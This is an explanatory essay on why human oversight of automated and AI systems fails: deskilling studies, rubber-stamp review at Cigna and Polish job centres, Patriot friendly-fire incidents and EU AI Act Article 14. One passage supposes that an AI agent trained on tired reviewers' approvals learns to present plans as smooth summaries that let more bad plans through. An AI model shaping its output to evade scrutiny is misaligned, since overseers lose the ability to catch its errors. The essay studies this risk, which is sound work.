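Designers should not count on takeover if a slow but ordinary person would run out of time. Uber's long-range radar could detect objects up to 180 metres away. At 30 metres per second, a driver alerted at that distance would have 3.9 seconds before having to brake. With the takeover times assumed earlier, about 22% of drivers would be too slow, even if the radar recognised every obstacle instantly. To give 99% of drivers enough time, the car would have to detect the obstacle about 305 metres away. A car with shorter-range sensors must either brake by itself at that speed or drive more slowly.

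Takeover is also a poor safeguard when the automation fails without warning, when the failure corrupts the information the person needs to understand it, or when one person supervises many systems that could fail together. It is much more dependable when, for example, a car is approaching the edge of its mapped area with a minute to spare and can park if nobody responds.

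## How reliance on automation erodes skill

Extra warning time helps only if the person taking over can still do the job. Automation can undermine that ability in three ways. Experts can lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling or skill decay. Learners who have always had help may never acquire the skills. And an organisation can lose the people who know the work well enough to teach it. These problems need different remedies, because a refresher course can restore a skill an expert has lost but won't give a junior programmer one they never had.

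### Which skills fade fastest

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined earlier studies of skill retention and found that people who stopped practising lost more ability on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2014, when they had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

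Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these reasoning tasks. Casner's team suggested that pilots may keep such skills if they stay mentally engaged in supervising. But the experiment did not follow pilots over the years, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from skills decaying. Some pilots may never have developed the skills in the first place. The co-pilots of Air France Flight 447, for example, had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

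If the pattern carries over to software, a programmer who relies on AI might still write a short function easily but struggle to trace faults through a large system, the skill they would need to check an agent's work.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

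Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared unaided procedures in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

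| Procedures | Number | Share with an adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

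A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI eroded the doctors' skill, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. The study also lacked a comparison with similar centres that had no AI during the same months, which would have helped.

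The last row of the table also fits poorly with a simple deskilling explanation. Randomised trials usually find that this software raises detection. The average gain was about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If the doctors had performed worse only when the software was off, detection with it on should have been well above 28.4%. Instead it was 25.3%, although the drop from 28.4% could be chance. Either the doctors had become worse in both conditions, or the patients or the workload had changed.

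The decline was also surprisingly fast. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani questions whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. They still did 47% of their procedures without AI, so they were getting regular practice. If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention seems a likelier mechanism than loss of skill.

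Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, there was no real change between the less experienced doctors' rates before AI and after its removal.

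This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%. The software hadn't helped them, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it, so a temporary effect could have appeared in Poland but not in Norway.

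A Japanese hospital had an arrangement more like the Polish one, with AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analyses 4,712 procedures there and finds that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study was not randomised, and three years of extra experience could have offset a loss of skill. The three studies leave deskilling in colonoscopy possible but unproven.

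### Learning with an AI's help

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The AI group was worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which all matter for checking an AI's work. According to The Decoder, engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them learn how it worked.

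InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and the more able or curious ones may have asked more questions.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students. Those who used AI took 16 minutes on average, while those who worked alone took 24. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Recalling a line is a crude test of programming skill, but someone who can't remember any of their code will probably find it harder to repair.

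The effect on skill depends much on what the AI provides. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. According to PsyPost, the hint version was also given the correct answers, so its advantage may come partly from making fewer mistakes.

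AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation.

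Something similar may happen in medical training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. Frequent alerts may have taught the AI-trained doctors to look more carefully. But with three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the difference.

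These results fit the idea that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and the AI explains, hints or comments. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, because the experiments randomised which tool people got or whether they had access to it, and never how much thinking they did.

Studies of longer use are observational. PPC Land reports on a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Users whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps these programmers used AI to support their practice instead of replacing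 it, or perhaps only those who used it that way qualified.

Good results with AI help can hide a worker's loss of skill from a manager. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it. Predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone.

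### When nobody is left to teach

Juniors traditionally learn by doing simple work while someone more experienced corrects them. If AI does the simple work, employers have less reason to hire juniors, and experts have fewer people to teach. Fan cites economic models of this process and early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. A fall in hiring doesn't yet show that firms are short of expertise, because a shortage would take years to appear. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) raises a related concern about Google Summer of Code, a programme in which experienced open-source developers mentor newcomers.

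Suppose a firm has 20 expert engineers, loses 8% of them a year and stops hiring juniors. After ten years, about nine experts remain. If the firm then resumes hiring and juniors take five years to become experts, fewer than six of the original 20 will be left when the first juniors are ready. Output may look fine throughout, because the remaining experts and the AI can handle ordinary work. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants that relied on former manual operators.

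### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for AI agents because "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, a person needs expertise, attention and a critical eye. But the agent takes over the tasks that maintain these abilities, and leaves the person to approve one action after another. As the person's judgement weakens, they approve more bad actions.

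The approvals may then affect the agent, because developers train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users accept their work. If a tired person approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the developer may count that approval as a success.

Suppose an agent can present its plans either in detail or as smooth summaries, and 100 of every 1,000 plans are bad in both cases. A tired reviewer spots 30 of the bad plans when they are detailed but only 10 when they are summarised, and so approves 970 detailed plans and 990 summaries. Training that rewards approval will favour summaries, although the plans are no better and 90 bad ones get through instead of 70. Reviewers then see less detail, which makes bad plans even harder to spot.

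Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and its links have very different amounts of support.

| Link in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Learners who let AI do the work learn less | Several randomised experiments, mostly short |
| Experts lose skill when they use AI | One study with a decline and two without, all in colonoscopy |
| Reviewers approve agents' actions too readily | Experimental and survey evidence of approval fatigue and careless approval |
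| Months of overseeing agents make people worse at it | Conjecture, supported by developers' own accounts |
| Careless approvals make agents' output harder to scrutinise | Conjecture, based partly on findings that users prefer agreeable models |

The argument most needs evidence that overseeing an agent makes people worse at catching its errors. A direct test would measure how well people catch an agent's errors before and after several months of overseeing it, and compare them with people who spent those months doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues don't report such a test. They cite brain recordings that show reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but the recordings don't measure whether anyone became a worse overseer.

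How much hasty approvals affect training also depends on what developers do with the data. A company could discard these approvals, or check a sample against an independent review. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI feedback is increasingly replacing human feedback, which they see as weakening human correction. This change would also reduce the influence of approvals given by tired reviewers.

### Adaptation, better tools and better alignment

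One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to read, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect adapting to be hard, but they don't show that people will fail to do it. The Norwegian and Japanese doctors kept their detection rates up, although they had a much more stable tool and a simpler task.

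Others expect better explanations, logs and interfaces to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and propose some interface changes themselves, but they doubt that such improvements are enough, because a person needs skill and attention to use an explanation, and no display can fix an exhausting shift or a badly chosen reviewer. The tutoring trial supports design changes more than they acknowledge, since changing how the AI responded removed most of the measured harm to learning. But those students still had to solve problems themselves, which an agent's supervisor may rarely do.

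A more radical objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI systems better with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on future progress, while people have to oversee today's agents. They also think some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs. If alignment training relies on people's approval, careless approvals could corrupt it. Better-aligned agents should need less correction, but establishing that they are better aligned requires people who can still recognise bad work.

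### Unaided practice, rotation and retraining

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, but this can harm patients. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a clinic that does 2,000 colonoscopies a year and switches off the software for one in ten would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients a year. The harm may be smaller than that suggests, because *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that many of the extra adenomas are tiny. When the doctors are like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing measurable from AI, the harm could be close to zero.

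Practising on old cases with known answers avoids any risk to patients. Two hours a month is about 1.25% of a full-time job, so an organisation with 100 reviewers would lose the equivalent of 1.25 full-time reviewers, plus the time to prepare cases. The pilot study suggests spending those hours on reasoning. A programmer would gain more from diagnosing a fault without AI than from writing routine code.

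The evidence that unaided practice preserves skill is indirect. The Japanese doctors worked without AI in half of the rooms and maintained their detection rate. The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their procedures without AI, but their detection rate fell. Neither study included doctors who always had AI, so neither can show whether the unaided work helped.

Rotation can mean moving people between different jobs or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. Changing jobs may relieve fatigue, but it preserves a skill only if the person uses that skill somewhere in the rotation. Each person who rotates in also needs time to catch up, as in the plants Bainbridge described.

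Airline pilots return to simulators for recurrent training throughout their careers. This training works best for rare situations that ordinary work doesn't provide, but the exercises have to resemble the real event, which the Air France co-pilots' airspeed training did not. In medicine, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* now includes requirements for maintaining competence. A panel of experts agreed on these requirements through structured rounds of consultation, so they are based on professional judgement, and nobody yet knows how much practice is enough.

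## When human oversight exists only on paper

A skilled, rested and alert reviewer can still have no influence over what a system does. Some organisations assign oversight to people who never see the relevant file, or whose managers expect them not to disagree. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish this nominal oversight from real oversight, because the organisation can truthfully report that a person signed every decision.

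### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the person can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result. A working stop button provides this power, and so does the right to disregard a recommendation. A broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default is only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what effect each possible intervention would have.

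Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, as may someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A recruiter who has to check hiring software for unfairness, but whose job is to invite only the most promising candidates, may not want to find a problem.

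Philosophers commonly hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if that person had power, knowledge and self-control. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation that withholds power or information from an overseer also removes much of the justification for blaming them later.

The definition is nearly true by construction, since someone who has the power to prevent a harm, knows how, is able to act and wants to will usually prevent it. It is more useful as a checklist for finding which of these conditions is missing. It doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, which Sterz and colleagues think depends on the setting.

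### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had software that checked the test or treatment on each claim against a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

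ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined internal records and found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, they would have needed 10,000 hours. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records.

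Cigna's doctors had the training and formal authority to judge a claim. Their main problem was a lack of information, because they could not make a medical judgement without the patient's file. Their incentives also favoured speed. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each doctor had cleared, and one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Cigna saved money both by denying claims and by not reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal denials made through the system. One patient who appealed, a physician, had been billed $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document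 one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the practice, saying manual review would cost too much for small bills.

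Muney's argument might justify automatic denials that are easy to appeal, where the law allows them. It doesn't justify the signature, which made each denial look like a medical judgement even though signing involved none.

### Polish job centres

According to GISWatch, Polish job centres used an automated system between 2014 and 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could get. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored every answer from 0 to 8. The total put the person in one of three profiles. About 2% were in the first, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

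Clerks had the authority to change a profile, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

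The government's case for the system probably made it even harder for clerks to disagree with a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how policymakers promoted the profiles as "objective", unlike the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff. A clerk who changed a profile was therefore using the kind of judgement that the system was supposed to replace.

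These clerks were better informed than Cigna's doctors, since they had met the person whose case they were deciding. But where managers banned changes, the clerks lacked the power to act on what they knew.

A low override rate does not by itself prove that oversight exists only on paper. Suppose a reviewer correctly overrides 8 of a system's 1,000 decisions, an override rate of 0.8%. If the system made 10 mistakes, the reviewer caught 80% of them, but if it made 200, the reviewer caught only 4%. To distinguish a careful reviewer from a rubber stamp, someone has to find out how many of the system's decisions were wrong.

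In a Polish government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Agreement is therefore probably not why staff left the system's results unchanged. But this evidence is indirect, because the published figures concern the system as a whole and don't show how many individual profiles were wrong. The evidence from Cigna is stronger because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, however accurate the software is.

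When the Human Rights Commissioner referred the Polish system to the Constitutional Court, the main legal objection was that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use, not that human oversight was ineffective.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) counts these as two of the system's 11 engagements in the war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's human factors assessment of the incidents.

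After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then created a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a target and found the F-18.

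The crews had formal power to intervene, and could abort a missile in flight. But automatic mode gave them few chances to influence the system's decisions, and under the standby arrangement an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The crews' training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army had taught them to trust the system without question. Self-control was also difficult in a job that a general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

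In Hawley's account, the crews were trying to protect their own side and did what the Army had trained them to do. The law required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, decision makers considered the requirement met even if control meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley has some stake in this explanation, because his account is personal and he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the rote training, and a senior technical investigator told him that his earlier report had predicted what happened.

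After the F-18 incident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, banned them from firing without a person's specific authorisation for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the ban effectively removed Patriot from combat. He still supports highly automated air defence for some threats, if crews have enough expertise to know when to doubt the automation.

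### Green's case against oversight policies

If oversight fails this easily, laws that rely on it may offer little protection. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) analyses 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

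Laws that restrict solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid because, read literally, they stop applying once any person takes part. This gives agencies an incentive to add a token reviewer. Many of these laws also let people request human review after an automated decision, but this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed.

Green argues that when people have discretion to override an algorithm, they use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out, so the higher detention rates don't prove that their decisions were wrong, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

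Policies on meaningful involvement usually call for reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all relevant information. Green doubts that any of this will help much. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree. Explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Risk scores also lead people to give risk more weight than other considerations, often without realising it.

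Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green thinks demanding more overrides would not address the real problem. If an agency would trust an algorithm only when people regularly corrected it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. An override quota could also do harm, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

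Green's other main objection is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. He finds this contradictory because a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose, while one that does still raises the court's concerns about errors and due process.

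This is slightly overstated, because a score could make no difference in one case and still be useful in others. But Green is right that discretion protects defendants only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

### Requiring proof or repairing oversight

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency must justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works. The agency must then publish the justification and win approval through a democratic review. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer. Green also does not want governments to remove the reviewer and rely on the algorithm alone.

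Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism of human oversight but warn against rejecting oversight altogether. They argue that a productive debate about whether oversight works must start by defining effective oversight. They also point to cases where people caught errors, such as in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many wrong risk scores. Green also mentions the Allegheny County study but considers it an exception.

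Others want to improve the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on work design to link features of the job to the four conditions. For instance, stimulating tasks and autonomy should support self-control, and a motivating job may encourage fitting intentions. Designers may still be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, according to the paper.

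The two sides partly agree. Green expects that research could improve oversight somewhat, and Sterz and colleagues would not count a signature without a file as oversight that works. They differ mainly over what to do while evidence is lacking. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, while Sterz and colleagues focus on improving the overseer's conditions.

Green's position seems right for decisions that can do severe and lasting harm, such as detention. But when unaided human decisions are poor, people continue to suffer from them while the agency gathers its evidence. A written justification can also become a formality, much like a reviewer's signature. Green's proposal is for government agencies, so it would not have covered Cigna.

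### Who takes the blame

Nominal oversight can also be unfair to the overseer, who may be blamed for something they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. She argues that the nearest person in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447.

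The aftermath of the F-18 incident fits this description. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias. He doubted that the launch crew even knew they had fired at an aircraft.

Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such an unreliable system into use.

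Someone in a crumple zone can still be partly to blame. The Detroit detectives could have checked the match against other evidence. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the distracted operator of the Uber test car but not the company. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same harm. The Uber operator had power and knowledge that the Patriot tactical director lacked, so she deserves more blame, but that doesn't excuse Uber's poor supervision.

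People's own sense of responsibility also depends on how much control they have. In a 2012 experiment with a simulated flight task, Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that people felt less in control as the automation did more. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

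That reaction seems reasonable, since people without a choice do have less influence. But it could make oversight worse, because someone who doesn't feel responsible may check less carefully. *Don't blame me* recommends that designers give overseers a real choice and enough information if oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. It describes this as less important if oversight is only meant to improve performance.

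Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify decisions could make overseers more attentive. But if only overrides require a written report, an overseer who suspects an error but can't easily prove it may let the output stand. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals would make the burden more equal.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal attempt to specify what overseers need. The official text, European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or allocating public benefits. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including by providing suitable interface tools. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental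 rights, including under foreseeable misuse.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to take, or both. This division makes sense because a provider can supply an override button but can't set the number of cases each reviewer has to check.

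Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. Good documentation and training can help with the understanding. Monitoring is harder, because people miss more faults when faults are rare, and documentation doesn't change that.
- Point (b) covers remaining aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the law names this one bias but leaves out exhaustion, motivation and other influences on judgement.
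- Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly. Sterz and colleagues note that it doesn't mention the input. A doctor may understand a risk score perfectly but not know that it depends on a reading from a loose sensor.
- Point (d) covers deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. This provides causal power on paper, which the Polish clerks also had.
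- Point (e) covers intervening in the system or stopping it in a safe state. This helps only if a safe state exists and the person notices the problem in time.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the same misleading resemblance fools them both, they could both miss close to 30%, so it matters that they work separately. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force could therefore be exempt in a case like the one in Detroit.

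Article 14 of the EU AI Act barely addresses the overseer's intentions or relationship with managers. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A manager's ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

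Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support its development.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

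The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 report lists 12 assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight, and gives an example of each going wrong.

| Mistaken assumption | Example from EDPS |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
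| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when shown wrong mammogram categories |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score when deciding what to do with suspects |
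| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm used to set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have suitable ways to override the system | Polish clerks could rarely make effective use of their right to change a profile |
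| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a flawed system | IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
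| Operators are able to do it | The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at her phone |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices |

These examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, because EDPS chose cases that went wrong. Some are also imperfect examples; the exam advisory group, for instance, was not operating the algorithm. The assumption that people and machines work better together holds in some settings.

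The most useful item on the list may be the idea that oversight can make up for a flawed system, because that idea affects what an organisation does before deployment. Managers who expect reviewers to catch errors have less reason to test the software properly or delay its release.

### Managers and colleagues

Several of these failures had more to do with the people around the reviewer than with the reviewer or the screen. The EDPS argues that operators have real power to intervene only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. The Polish managers who banned overrides were themselves afraid of the authorities above them, so training the clerks would not have solved the problem.

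Sometimes an organisation influences what its reviewers want to do as well as what they dare to do. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review. They understood the system well enough to object, according to EDPS, but management's targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

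EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre which suggests that this can happen even without explicit targets. In experiments, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, with recommendations from an AI without that design, or with no recommendations. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were explicit or implied. If an employer benefits from a biased system, its staff may therefore be poor at correcting the bias, however good their tools are.

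The EDPS report recommends secure contracts, reasonable hours, enough time for review, and a say for workers' representatives and affected communities in how organisations design and use these systems. These proposals are plausible, but the report supports them mostly with examples of workers in bad conditions, such as content moderators who judge disturbing material within seconds and often get no counselling. It does not compare similar workplaces with and without the improvements.

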